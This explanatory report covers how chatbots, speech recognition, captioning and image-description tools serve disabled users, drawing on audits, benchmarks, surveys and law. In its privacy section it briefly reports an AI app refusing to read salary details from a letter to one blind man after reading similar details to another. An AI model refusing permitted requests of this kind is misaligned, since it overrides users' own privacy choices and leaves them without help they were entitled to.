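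Unlike most web pages, a chatbot shows its answer a few words at a time after the user sends a message, and a blind person can't see it arriving. In *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users*, Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna (2025) tested how four chatbots' websites handled this. The evaluators included three blind experts, each with more than 20 years' experience of screen readers.

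| Chatbot | Tells the user it is working on an answer | Answer read aloud automatically |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot | No | Yes |
| Gemini | Yes | No |
| Perplexity | Sometimes | No |

The experts could use all four tools, but going back to reread an answer took many keystrokes in each one, and no "Copy" button had a label saying which answer it would copy. People with less experience would probably struggle more.

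Automated checkers missed much of this. The checker Lighthouse scored all four sites above 90 percent. Checkers also disagree with each other. The review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) describes an older comparison in which Google's Bard passed one checker but had 26 issues in another, while ChatGPT failed the first and had none of those issues in the second. A high automated score is therefore weak evidence that a blind person can use a chatbot.

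### Audits of the main chatbots

ONCE, the Spanish organisation for blind people, tests phone apps with VoiceOver (Apple's screen reader) and a braille display. Its January 2026 *Ficha aplicaciones móviles* for the free version of ChatGPT lists many faults. VoiceOver lost its place in long conversations, and in voice mode its speech overlapped with the chatbot's reply. For people with low vision, the app cut off menu options and past chats at large text sizes.

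When ONCE tested the Claude app in July 2026, it worked much better for people with low vision than for blind and deafblind people, who faced significant barriers. VoiceOver skipped parts of a conversation, so a user could miss a message without knowing. Blind people who listened to VoiceOver could slide a finger around the screen to look for missing text, but braille display users did not have this option.

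In Meta's AI app, choosing to add a picture to a new chat opened a window that VoiceOver users could not close without force-quitting the app, according to ONCE. The same app sets up the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which some blind people use to identify products.

Google's *Gemini Accessibility Conformance Report* (2025) lists faults in the web version of Gemini for education. In about two-thirds of the 31 functions tested, including starting a new chat, a screen reader might not announce new content. Some functions did not work with a keyboard alone. These findings are credible because Google has little reason to exaggerate faults in its own product.

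*Screen Reader Experience Analysis on claude.ai* (wiscer, 2026), an independent test of Claude's website, reports that the site did not announce when an answer was finished, and that a screen reader could not read the list of keyboard shortcuts. The author makes a browser add-on that fixes such faults, so the findings call for some caution. But a blind reader of the analysis commented that they had written their own script to fix the missing announcement, and that the script made the site usable for them every day.

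Disabled users can also lose access suddenly. In *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA*, a forum post from July 2026, a paying ChatGPT subscriber, Darren12 (2026), reported that pressing Enter on the "Deep Research" option often turned on the microphone instead. NVDA is a free screen reader for Windows. Other blind users confirmed the fault, and on the same day one of them suggested simulating a mouse click, which worked. A beginner who didn't know about the forum might have concluded that they couldn't use the feature.

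Nearly all of this testing concerns blind people, and none of these audits lists a switch or voice control among the equipment used. Preston and Rezwana's *The Accessibility Landscape of Co-Creative AI Systems* provides the closest evidence, from tests in 2025 of 26 tools for making images, music and text. Twenty had functions that a keyboard could not operate, which many switch users would be unable to use either. None of the five music tools had a text or visual version of the music for deaf people. Some of the 26 were old research projects, so mainstream products may do better.

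Chatbots can also produce inaccessible material. In a small trial by Amado-Salvatierra, teaching materials met 24 percent of the accessibility criteria on average when made with an ordinary prompt, and 97 percent when the prompt included detailed accessibility instructions. One person did all the scoring and there was only one item of each type, but the difference is very large, so a blind student's ability to read AI-made slides may depend on how the teacher words the prompt.

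### How speech recognition goes wrong

Modern speech recognition models train on huge collections of recordings with correct transcripts, learning which sounds usually go with which words. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) describes how a single model now turns sound directly into words, whereas older systems used separate parts for sounds, spellings and likely word sequences.

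Most commercial speech recognition systems are trained on fluent speech by non-disabled people, according to *EvolveCaptions* (2025), a paper on captioning for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. A person with dysarthria may blur consonants, distort vowels or speak unusually slowly. These sounds are rare in the training recordings, so the model outputs the words that would be most likely if a typical speaker had made them.

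Researchers usually measure the result with the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones (substitutions), D is the number it left out (deletions), and I is the number it added (insertions). N is the number of words the person said. Suppose someone says "please turn the heating off at nine and call Sam", and the system writes "please turn the eating off nine and then call Sam". It replaced "heating", dropped "at" and added "then", which makes three errors in ten words, or 30 percent. The rate can go above 100 percent if the system adds enough words.

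The error rate treats all words as equally important. In *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025), one system transcribed "how do you spell exercise" as "how do you feel exercise", an error rate of 20 percent. Another transcribed it as "how to spell exercise", which keeps the meaning but has an error rate of 40 percent. Across systems, though, error rates and scores for meaning agreed closely.

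### Error rates for different speakers

The best transcription systems now get about 2 percent of words wrong when people read aloud and 5 to 12 percent wrong when they talk spontaneously, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*. In 2005 the best systems had error rates of 20 to 30 percent.

How well speech recognition works for people with dysarthria depends on how severe it is. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services. For mild dysarthria, the best got 1 to 2 percent of words wrong. For severe dysarthria, every service got more than 51 percent wrong. General AI models that accept speech directly, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, did no better than ordinary speech recognition on the severe cases. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe word for word cut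 its error rate from 60 to 53 percent, mainly because it stopped switching into other languages.

The recordings came from only eight people, two of them with mild dysarthria, and newer models may do better. But the gap in results between mild and severe dysarthria is too large to dismiss. Severe dysarthria often comes with conditions that also make typing difficult, such as cerebral palsy, so dictation may work worst for the people who need it most.

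Results for deaf speakers vary just as widely. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), Amazon's Alexa made no errors with half the participants. It recognized nothing that two others said, and often did not respond when they used its wake word. Error rates for the rest ranged from 0.6 to 31 percent. Forty-five percent of participants chose a touchscreen with AI suggestions as the easiest of three methods, and 35 percent chose speaking naturally.

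Accents also affect how well speech recognition works. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five large companies' systems had an average error rate of 35 percent for Black Americans and 19 percent for white Americans. In 2023 researchers in Edinburgh tested recorded conversations between people with many different English accents, including second-language speakers. The best system got 19.7 percent of words wrong, compared with 2.7 percent for Americans reading aloud, partly because conversation is harder to transcribe than reading. Systems have improved since, but a Nigerian man in London who has had a stroke may still face errors from both his accent and his dysarthria, and testing each separately won't show how they combine.

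### New datasets and personal models

Training on more recordings of disabled people makes speech recognition much more accurate. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, collects speech from Americans, Canadians and Puerto Ricans with speech disabilities. For a competition, Zheng and colleagues gave researchers about 334 hours of these recordings, from 424 people, and kept back recordings of another 100 people for testing. The best existing system they tried without extra training had an error rate of 17.8 percent. The winning team trained another existing model on the new recordings and reached 8.1 percent on speakers who were not in the training data. The scoring was slightly generous, because the organisers capped the error for each recording at 100 percent and ignored stumbles and self-corrections when that improved the system's score.

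Zheng and colleagues cite research finding that the lowest speech recognition error rates fell threefold for dysarthric speech between 2008 and 2023, and fivefold for other speech. Whether the gap narrowed depends on the measure. For example, if the error rates had started at 60 percent for dysarthric speech and 20 percent for other speech, they would have ended at 20 and 4 percent. The difference would have shrunk from 40 percentage points to 16, but the error rate for dysarthric speech would have risen from three times the rate for other speech to five times.

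A model trained on one person's voice can help people whom general systems fail. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes one built for a Czech speaker whom other people found hard to understand. Eight strangers who transcribed short recordings of the speaker made more errors than there were letters, and four of the speaker's own assistants averaged 71 errors per 100 letters. Training data usually depends on someone writing down what the speaker said, but if the speaker reads set phrases aloud, the correct words are known in advance.

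To train speech recognition on their own voice, a person has to record themselves speaking, which can be exhausting if they find speaking hard. They may have to make more recordings as a progressive illness changes their voice. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes a free toolkit from Google's Project Euphonia, with an app for recording phrases and ready-made code for training a model. A person without technical skills would probably need someone to help them run the code.

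### Do voice interfaces increase discrimination?

Talking to a chatbot could help people who can't read well or can't type. But Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* that a voice reveals things about the speaker that typing can hide, and that AI models treat people differently as a result.

Researchers gave eight models 1,370 recordings of everyday speech, matched so that a man and a woman of similar age and accent said the same words. The models had to pick which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant". Five of the eight leaned significantly towards stereotypes. The most biased, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a log odds ratio of 0.63 for professions, so the odds that it chose the typically male job were nearly twice as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. If it chose "lawyer" for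 50 of 100 women, it would choose it for about 65 of 100 men.

The researchers then gave the models the same words as text, with a typical man's or woman's name attached. Gemini's figure fell to 0.23. On professions, GPT-4o showed more bias with text (0.40) than with voice (0.09), so voice does not always make bias worse. Pitch was an important cause. When the researchers lowered the highest voices to the pitch of the lowest, the difference between the two groups' results almost disappeared.

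Holtermann and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 Americans. A third said they would use chatbots more if they could talk to them. But 43.6 percent said they would avoid a voice system that guessed traits like their gender or ethnicity and adjusted its answers to match. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 43 percent were strongly concerned about this, compared with 8 percent of daily users.

The experiments show that the models react to voices, but the test was artificial because people rarely ask a chatbot to guess their job from a recording. The researchers did not test whether women got worse help with a letter or a medical question, and they did not test disabled speakers. The survey recruited native English speakers online, so it provides little evidence about people who can't read.

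The argument could still matter a great deal for disabled people. A woman who worries about her voice can type instead, but someone who can't use their hands may have to speak. If they have dysarthria, a model might also treat them as less intelligent, as people sometimes do. Converting speech to text first would mean the chatbot never receives the voice, but for someone with severe dysarthria it would bring back the transcription errors.

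### Which disabilities developers serve

Research on the accessibility of generative AI concentrates on visual impairment and neglects speech and hearing impairments, among other areas, according to Preston and Rezwana. Speech data is also uneven across disabilities. In Zheng and colleagues' competition, people with Parkinson's disease supplied 73 percent of the training speech because the project collecting the recordings recruited only them for most of 2023. The test included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke to report results for each group separately. All the recordings were in English, so they do little to help speakers of languages with less AI support.

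Market size is an obvious reason for some of these differences. About 15 percent of American adults, or 40 million people, have some trouble hearing. Dysarthria affects an estimated 170 people per 100,000, according to Alsayegh and Masood. That would be about 580,000 Americans, only some of whom have the severe form. Captions also have a market among people who can hear, such as commuters who watch videos with the sound off.

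Software costs a lot to develop and little to copy, so tools for small groups cost more per user. If a speech recogniser for people with severe dysarthria cost $5 million to develop and had 20,000 users, the development cost would be $250 per user. For a captioning tool with the same development cost and 20 million users, it would be 25 cents.

Disabled people's low average income makes this worse, because it affects which tools companies build as well as who can buy them. If the recogniser were worth $1,000 to each of the 20,000 people, because it lets them talk to strangers, but they could afford only $50, the total benefit would be $20 million, four times the cost. The company would earn just $1 million, so it would have no commercial reason to make the recogniser.

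Schools, governments and insurers can change this calculation by paying on disabled people's behalf or by refusing to buy inaccessible products. Google's report on Gemini probably covers the version for education because public schools and universities often ask for such reports before they buy. Companies also act for reasons other than sales. For example, researchers from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft helped write the paper on the speech competition.

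People with intellectual disabilities have benefited less from this kind of pressure. A buyer can easily check whether a button has a name, but checking whether a person with Down syndrome understands an answer is much harder. People with several disabilities are also easy to overlook, as the braille users of Claude's app found.

### What the law requires

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since 28 June 2025, covers a list of products and services, including smartphones, computers, e-books, consumer banking and online shopping. The list does not mention chatbots. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions online has to make the buying process accessible, but it is less clear how far this duty extends to the chatbot itself. A bank that puts a chatbot in its app has a clearer duty to make it accessible, because the act covers consumer banking. Very small service companies are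 exempt, which could include some makers of specialist disability apps.

The EU's AI Act adds accessibility requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to delay them until December 2027. An ordinary chatbot is not normally high-risk, but since August 2026 companies have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, and to give that information in an accessible form.

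Accessibility requirements in American law depend more on who provides the technology. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology, under standards in force since January 2018. In 2024 the Justice Department adopted a rule under the Americans with Disabilities Act that requires state and local governments' websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. The department set deadlines of April 2026 for larger governments and April 2027 for smaller ones, then moved in 2026 to delay both by a year. The rule would cover a chatbot that a state university provides for its students.

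The Americans with Disabilities Act also bans discrimination by private businesses that serve the public, but no federal regulation sets a technical standard for their websites. Courts disagree about whether the act covers businesses that exist only online, as most AI companies' consumer services do.

None of these laws sets a maximum error rate. A dictation app with perfectly labelled buttons could meet WCAG and still get half of a dysarthric person's words wrong. The European act requires products that use speech to offer an alternative, but typing is a poor alternative for someone who can't use their hands.

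Accessibility standards written for pages that stay the same are also hard to apply to generative AI. A chatbot might produce a well-structured table for one user and an unreadable one for the next. ADA Compliance Pros, a compliance company, found no official guidance on how to report the accessibility of a feature whose output varies. Gross (2026) also argues in *Accessibility Fairness Practices in AI Applications for People with Disabilities* that current regulations fail to account for generative AI, and proposes a separate set of tests for it.

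*Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* predicts that regulation will be less effective than research and innovation, because AI changes faster than the law. It calls for standard tests that developers can run before release to check whether a model is biased against disabled people. For speech recognition, such a test could report error rates separately for mild and severe dysarthria, so that buyers could see how well the product works for each group.

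## Errors, checking and privacy

An AI error can be more dangerous to someone who can't check the output. If a visual description tool reads a 100 mg tablet as 200 mg, a sighted man can spot the mistake on the packet, but a blind woman who lives alone may take the wrong dose. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) pointed out that many disabled people have to rely on AI output they can't verify. It also reported that blind people trusted an AI's image captions even when the captions made little sense.

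Like blind people, other disabled people can also find it hard to check AI output. A deaf man may not know that the speaker said "fifteen" when the captions say "fifty". A woman with an intellectual disability who asks a chatbot to simplify a letter can't easily compare the result with the original. To check, they need a relative, a paid assistant, a second tool or some knowledge of the subject, and some people have far more of these than others.

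### The net benefit of an AI answer

A simple formula shows how much the ability to notice errors matters:

Net benefit = V − C − e × m × L

V is the value of the help, and C is the time, money or help a user spends to check whether an answer is right. The share of wrong answers is e, the chance of missing an error is m, and L is the average loss from a missed error. A result of zero means the user is no better off than without the help.

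Suppose, using invented numbers, that the help is worth £5, checking costs £1, 5 percent of answers are wrong and a missed error costs £200.

| | Catches 90% of errors | Catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the help | 5 | 5 |
| Checking cost | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss | 0.05 × 0.1 × 200 = 1 | 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 |
| Net benefit | 3 | −4 |

Both people use the same tool and spend the same on checking, but one gains 3 and the other loses 4. With these numbers, a user has to catch at least 60 percent of errors to break even.

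A more accurate tool would help the second person more. If the error rate fell from 5 to 1 percent, the first person's gain would rise from 3 to 3.8, while the second person would go from losing 4 to gaining 2.4. The gap between them would shrink from 7 to 1.4. More accurate models could therefore reduce this inequality even if nobody got better at checking.

For many tasks, checking isn't worth the trouble. If the worst outcome is opening the wrong tin of soup, a loss of 2, a person who never checks still gains 4.9. The formula uses an average loss, although most errors cause no loss and a few are very serious. It also ignores the fact that a wrong answer is no help even if the user catches it.

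Money affects several parts of the formula. Buying the wrong £60 item is a nuisance for someone with savings, but can leave someone without savings short of food. A man whose sighted wife is in the next room can check an answer more easily than one who has to wait for a paid assistant. Be My Eyes reduces this difference because its sighted volunteers are free, but the caller needs a working connection and has to be willing to show a stranger what needs checking, such as a letter.

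### How often visual descriptions are wrong

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured an AI app's errors in daily use. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used the app, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The app described each photo in one sentence, and users could then ask questions about it. The researchers compared the answers with the photos.

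About 92 percent of the 551 descriptions contained no false information, but the app did much worse at answering questions. It correctly answered 57 percent of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photo, and gave false information in reply to 22 percent. The rest of the replies were mostly refusals and incomplete answers. When people asked about text or graphics, 35 percent of replies contained something false, such as a wrong address, cooking time or medicine dose.

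These errors were often hard to notice. Participants rated the app's trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average, and they typically gave low ratings when they had found an error by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould on it. The app reported none, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould.

If 35 percent of answers are wrong and the other invented numbers stay the same, the person who catches 90 percent of errors gains as long as a missed error costs less than about £115 on average. The person who catches 20 percent gains only if a missed error costs less than about £14 on average, which is probably true for a recipe but not for a prescription.

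AI models identify products much less accurately when the photo is poor. Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 photos that blind people had taken of products. The best, GPT-4.1, correctly identified 98.5 percent of products in good photos but only 74.9 percent in photos that were blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed, an error rate about 17 times as high. A person whose hands shake would therefore get more wrong answers from the same app than someone with steady hands.

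The test marked captions strictly. They had to give the right brand and variety, so "beans" was wrong for a tin of kidney beans, although an incomplete answer is less dangerous than a false one. But the test was also easier than everyday use, because the researchers left out photos that most human captioners couldn't recognise, and blind people take many of those. Models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice. *SceneScout* (2025) tested AI descriptions of street images and found that most were accurate but that the errors were often subtle and plausible.

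Researchers know much less about how much harm these errors cause. According to *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, a systematic review, studies of tools that recognise medicines measure how often the tool is right, but not what happens to patients, so it is hard to give a realistic value for L.

### How blind users check an answer

Many blind people test a tool on things they already know. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), participants compared descriptions with what they knew from touch, remaining sight, experience or earlier help from sighted people. This is a sensible way to learn a tool's weaknesses, but it works better for some errors than others. Touch can show that a bottle the AI called square is round, but not that the AI misread 6 mg on the label as 8 mg.

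Participants in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) planned ahead to ask trusted sighted friends or relatives about high-risk tasks, and checked low-risk ones when it was convenient. They also switched between apps, but this did not always resolve their doubts. For example, if one app gives a dose and the other can't find any text, the user still doesn't know whether the dose is right.

People seem to check least where errors are common. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind participants checked text less often than descriptions or the locations of objects, and generally trusted text that matched their expectations. Yet Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found a high rate of false answers about text, and a wrong cooking time usually sounds as reasonable as the right one. In Garg and colleagues' survey, more than half of respondents said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

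Good experiences can also make people less careful. One participant in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gradually stopped cross-checking after repeated accurate answers. That may be reasonable if the tool has improved. The danger is that someone who trusts a tool because it describes scenes well will also trust it to read medicine labels. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research in which blind users sometimes overestimated AI's authority and reliability.

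Software can make checking easier. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) gave 15 blind people AI descriptions of nine images chosen to be difficult or ambiguous. Depending on the image, participants got a single description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, or a combined version that pointed out where the models agreed and disagreed. They had up to four minutes per image to say which claims seemed unreliable.

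Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image with a single description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the combined version. They also trusted the AI less with the combined version, rating its reliability at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 5.78 with a single description. Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary of agreements and disagreements best.

The increase in flagged claims overstates how much better people got at catching errors. Nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so there were more to find, and Chen and colleagues don't report what share of all the errors participants caught. Some flagged claims were true. One participant doubted a correct detail about Romania on a map because it appeared in only some of the models' descriptions. Comparing models also can't reveal an error that all of them make.

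The experiment showed that a single description offers poor clues to its own accuracy. Participants often judged a description by how detailed it was or how certain it sounded. One woman considered a description very reliable because it avoided words like "perhaps", but the image it described had produced some of the most factual errors. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which blind people caught only about half of an object recogniser's errors. In the invented example, someone who caught half the errors would lose 1.

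For medicines, a person can often avoid the problem by labelling the container in advance. *Interventions to improve the safe and effective use of medicines*, a review of seven studies of support for people with impaired vision, includes braille labels and plastic rings that let people tell eye drop bottles apart by touch. Someone has to attach the right label or ring, but the blind person can then check the bottle alone every day at almost no cost.

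### Harm and accuracy in the AFB survey

The AFB survey asked AI users whether a mistake had ever hurt them or made their life harder, and Silverman and colleagues report how many people described such harm. The percentages in the table are rough estimates based on these counts and the share of each group that used each tool.

| | Disabled users harmed | Non-disabled users harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants | 121 (13%) | 76 (13%) |
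| Automatic captions | 72 (16%) | 15 (6%) |
| Visual description tools | 91 (19%) | 15 (9%) |

Disabled and non-disabled people reported harm from voice assistants at about the same rate, but disabled users were two to three times as likely as non-disabled users to report harm from captions and visual descriptions. They may depend on these tools more, or they may use them more often and so encounter more errors. The true rates of harm could be higher in both groups because some errors go unnoticed and therefore unreported.

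Some mistakes were only irritating, but others could have been serious. Captions showed one person the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. Another participant used AI to read tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader, and a human check prevented serious filing mistakes. A third asked AI for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The user noticed the error because the medicine came in a tube, but the same invented dose could easily have sounded right for a packet of tablets.

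In the survey, disabled users were more likely than non-disabled users to call visual descriptions "mostly accurate" (56.3 percent compared with 46.4), but less likely to say this about captions (50.5 percent compared with 58.5). Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people are better at detecting errors in captions than in visual descriptions. This makes sense because a wrong word often makes a caption nonsensical, while a description with a wrong colour still sounds normal.

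About 460 disabled participants used captions, but only 88 people in the whole survey were deaf or hard of hearing. So at least four-fifths of the disabled caption users had other disabilities, and most of those people could presumably hear the speech. The caption users' ratings are therefore weak evidence of how well deaf people detect errors.

The two groups may also have used the tools for different tasks. A blind person might ask what colour a shirt is, while a sighted person might ask about a complicated chart. In the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the AI correctly answered 77 percent of questions about visual features such as colour. For questions about text, only 41 percent of its answers were at least partly correct and added nothing false. With differences that large, the tasks alone could easily explain a 10-point gap in ratings. Similarly, someone who relies on captions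 in a noisy meeting will see more errors than someone who turns them on for a film.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both groups the same images and recordings, with planted errors, and counting how many each group noticed.

### Using AI without trusting it

Some disabled people use AI even though they expect it to make mistakes or misuse their data. For *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held seven online focus groups with 20 disabled Americans, 17 of whom used generative AI. They recruited participants mainly through disability organisations. The participants had a wide range of disabilities, and half had more than one.

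According to the researchers, none of the participants trusted AI unconditionally. Fran, one participant, said she generally didn't trust AI but used it because it gave her access in an inaccessible world. Emory distrusted it too, but had trouble finding work and needed help to write in the style employers expect. Lex started running emails through ChatGPT after a professor shouted at them for sounding unprofessional. Without AI, these people sometimes faced a lost job or a humiliating conversation, so its help was valuable enough to outweigh a lot of risk.

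The researchers may apply this explanation too broadly in places. Kim, who has dyslexia and chronic fatigue, said she trusted the tools because she used them every day. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as necessity rather than real confidence, but she may have meant what she said. The study had 20 participants, too few to show how common reluctant use is. The researchers didn't report incomes, and eight of the ten participants who reported their education level had a degree.

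Several participants said they had to work to make the answers usable. Some compared ChatGPT's answers with those from Google or a second chatbot. Kim asked her doctor the same questions she had asked the AI, which let her check its answers without admitting where they came from. Lex pointed out that people with little energy may have to skip checking. Johnson and colleagues add that people with memory problems may lose track of which answers they have already checked.

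Race, language and gender affected how well AI tools worked for disabled users. Tonya, a Black woman with diabetes, found that answers about her condition didn't apply to Black people unless she mentioned her race. Sara's requests for pictures of people usually produced white men. Jasmine, who is deaf and mainly uses American Sign Language, avoided the tools partly because she couldn't sign to them. But Alexander, a Black man with mild dyslexia, liked that ChatGPT understood his slang and abbreviations and replied in standard English. Thomas, who is blind and bilingual, used it to translate letters for his Spanish-speaking mother.

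### What access tasks reveal

A blind person who photographs a bank letter for an AI tool sends their name, address and balance to a company, whereas a sighted person can read the letter without sharing it. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found sensitive content in 91 of the 551 entries (16.5 percent), including medical and financial information and people's faces. Captioning tools can also send a company what colleagues say in a meeting. People who use a chatbot to help with a disability benefit claim may disclose their diagnosis, income and which daily tasks they can't manage.

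People can't always decide in advance what to reveal. Thomas asked a trusted person to read some documents because he didn't know what was on them and couldn't tell whether they were safe to show an AI. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* asked their father where to point the camera to keep the account number out of the picture. This works for a form with a fixed layout, but not for an unexpected letter.

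Most participants in the focus groups readily told AI about their disability, because it gave better answers when they did. They were more protective of other information. Maddy used a false name, and others avoided uploading important documents.

Blind people's willingness to use AI for private documents depends heavily on whether the tool saves or shares the images. In the AFB survey, 60 percent of blind and low-vision users of visual descriptions preferred AI to a human reader if the tool neither saved nor shared the images, but only 16 percent did if it shared them with a technology company. Among sighted users, the figures were 55 and 21 percent. Some participants also said their employers banned AI for privacy reasons, although it would have helped them work.

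An AI model that runs on the user's own device doesn't send images anywhere, but it can be expensive or less accurate. Garg and colleagues ran two such models, Llama and Molmo, on a machine with two professional graphics cards that cost thousands of dollars each. Llama identified 44 percent of products in poor photos and Molmo identified 36 percent, compared with 75 percent for GPT-4.1, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Local models have improved since, but people who can't afford a powerful computer or a recent phone still have fewer private options.

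Poorer disabled people probably have less choice about what they reveal to AI tools, though a consumer subscription wouldn't necessarily give them more privacy. They may have no employer to provide a business account with stricter data terms, and no one at home they trust to read a letter. They also face more forms that ask about their health and money. But richer people use AI more, so they may reveal more in total. The AFB and focus group studies didn't compare disabled people by income, so neither shows whether poorer disabled people give up more privacy.

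Safety rules can also override a user's decision to have AI, rather than a person, read private information. The app in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study read one man a letter that included details of his salary, but refused to read similar information to another man. The second man would then have to show the letter to a person, even if he had chosen AI to avoid doing so.

### Human helpers also make mistakes and intrude

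An AI tool that makes mistakes may still be better than the available human help. A tired relative can misread a dose, and a volunteer may know nothing about medicines. Garg and colleagues examined existing captions of blind people's photos and found that the paid workers who wrote them varied in whether they identified products correctly. A fair comparison would give the same photos and questions to an AI, a volunteer and a relative, and count the serious errors each made.

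Human help can also invade privacy more than an AI tool does. A daughter who reads her father's post learns about his debts. A woman may not want her partner to know she has bought a pregnancy test, and asking him to read it could put her in danger if he is controlling. Be My Eyes volunteers see live video of a stranger's home, and *LidSonic V2.0*, a paper on assistive devices, notes that users share personal information during these calls.

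Blind people weigh these risks differently depending on what they want to protect. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 56 percent said they would mostly or always use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, often because they would be embarrassed to ask a person. When the security of their data mattered most, 47 percent would mostly rely on people. One respondent explained that a person can tell only so many others, while an AI tool may give more companies access to the data. When safety mattered most, more than half would mostly rely on people.

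Because human helpers also make mistakes, users should compare an AI tool with the help they would otherwise have, though AI errors still matter. For someone with a reliable, discreet assistant, a tool that misreads a third of labels may be worse than that help. Someone who would otherwise leave a letter unopened may gain a lot from the same tool, even if they have to find a person to confirm the one figure that matters.

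## When AI replaces human help and offline services

An AI tool can harm people who never use it if it leads an organisation to cut the help they relied on. Suppose a council spends £100,000 a year on an advice line that 20,000 people phone, or £5 per caller. If the council adds a chatbot to its website and 18,000 of them switch, the line then costs £50 per caller, which gives the council a reason to shorten its hours or close it. The 2,000 who still phone probably include many who can't use the chatbot, such as people with no suitable device. Cutting the line could leave them worse off, even though the chatbot may help the other 18,000.

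### Automatic captions and human captioners

American telephone captions provide unusually good evidence of AI replacing human help, because a public fund pays for both human and automatic captions by the minute. Captioned telephone service lets people with hearing difficulties read what the other person is saying while they listen. Phone companies pay into the fund, so the captions are free to users. Before 2020, a human assistant produced them, usually by repeating the other person's words into speech recognition software. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the service, had allowed companies to caption calls without an assistant since 2018.

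The FCC's *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) reports that the share of captioned telephone minutes that were fully automatic rose from about 15 percent in July 2021 to 85 percent by December 2023. Total use would have had to grow almost sixfold for human-assisted minutes to stay the same, but the FCC found only that demand had returned to roughly its earlier trend after the pandemic. Automatic captions must therefore have replaced a lot of human captioning.

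The fund's payment rates encouraged this. Companies received $1.30 a minute for either kind of caption, but in 2023 automatic captions cost them about $0.60 a minute and human-assisted ones $1.04, so they made about $0.70 a minute on automatic captions and $0.26 on human-assisted ones. Users also increasingly picked automatic captions when they had a choice. But human-assisted captions made up a much larger share of minutes at companies that let users choose than at companies that decided for them. Some of that difference may be because people who want a human assistant look for a company that offers one.

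For the year from July 2026, the FCC's *Order* (2026) sets the rates the agency pays at $0.95 a minute for automatic captions and $1.45 for captions made with an assistant, plus $0.23 if the assistant earns at least $18.38 an hour.

Regulators and users disagree about the quality of automatic captions. According to the FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), automatic captions often approach or surpass the accuracy of human ones, and are faster and cheaper. But in the AFB survey, 64 percent of people who used AI captions said human captions were better, and only 14 percent preferred AI captions (Hanuschock and Silverman, *Innovation for Access*, 2026). The survey is weak evidence about phone calls, though, because only 54 of these 842 people were deaf or hard of hearing, and the question covered captions in general, including those on recorded videos, which a human can correct before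 anyone sees them.

Averages can also hide bad calls. If nine calls in ten are 98 percent accurate and the tenth is 68 percent accurate, the average is 95 percent, but the tenth call may be impossible to follow. If accents or background noise cause most of the errors, the same people will get the bad calls repeatedly. Three American organisations, including the National Association of the Deaf, make this argument in the Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic's *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024). They expect most of their members to keep using automatic captions where these work well, but they want a right to choose a human at the start of a call, or to switch to one when the software fails.

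Choosing a different company does not solve the problem, because nobody can switch during a call. People in prisons and emergency shelters may also have to use the company the institution has picked.

Human help is even scarcer in text relay, a service in which the user types and the other person hears speech. In January 2026, T-Mobile was the only company offering it with human assistants, while two others offered fully automatic versions. The fund pays $2.27 a minute for both, which gives companies an incentive to drop assistants. The FCC has tried to reduce a similar incentive for captioned calls.

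The price difference is larger outside phone calls. A speech-to-text reporter in Britain costs at least £78 an hour, while automatic captions come with most meeting software. People who need a human captioner may not find one. A caption user writing in The JCR, a magazine for court reporters and captioners, describes a critical gynaecology appointment at which automatic captions couldn't handle the doctor's accent and fast speech, and says in-person captioners are hard to get for short appointments.

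### Signing avatars and interpreters

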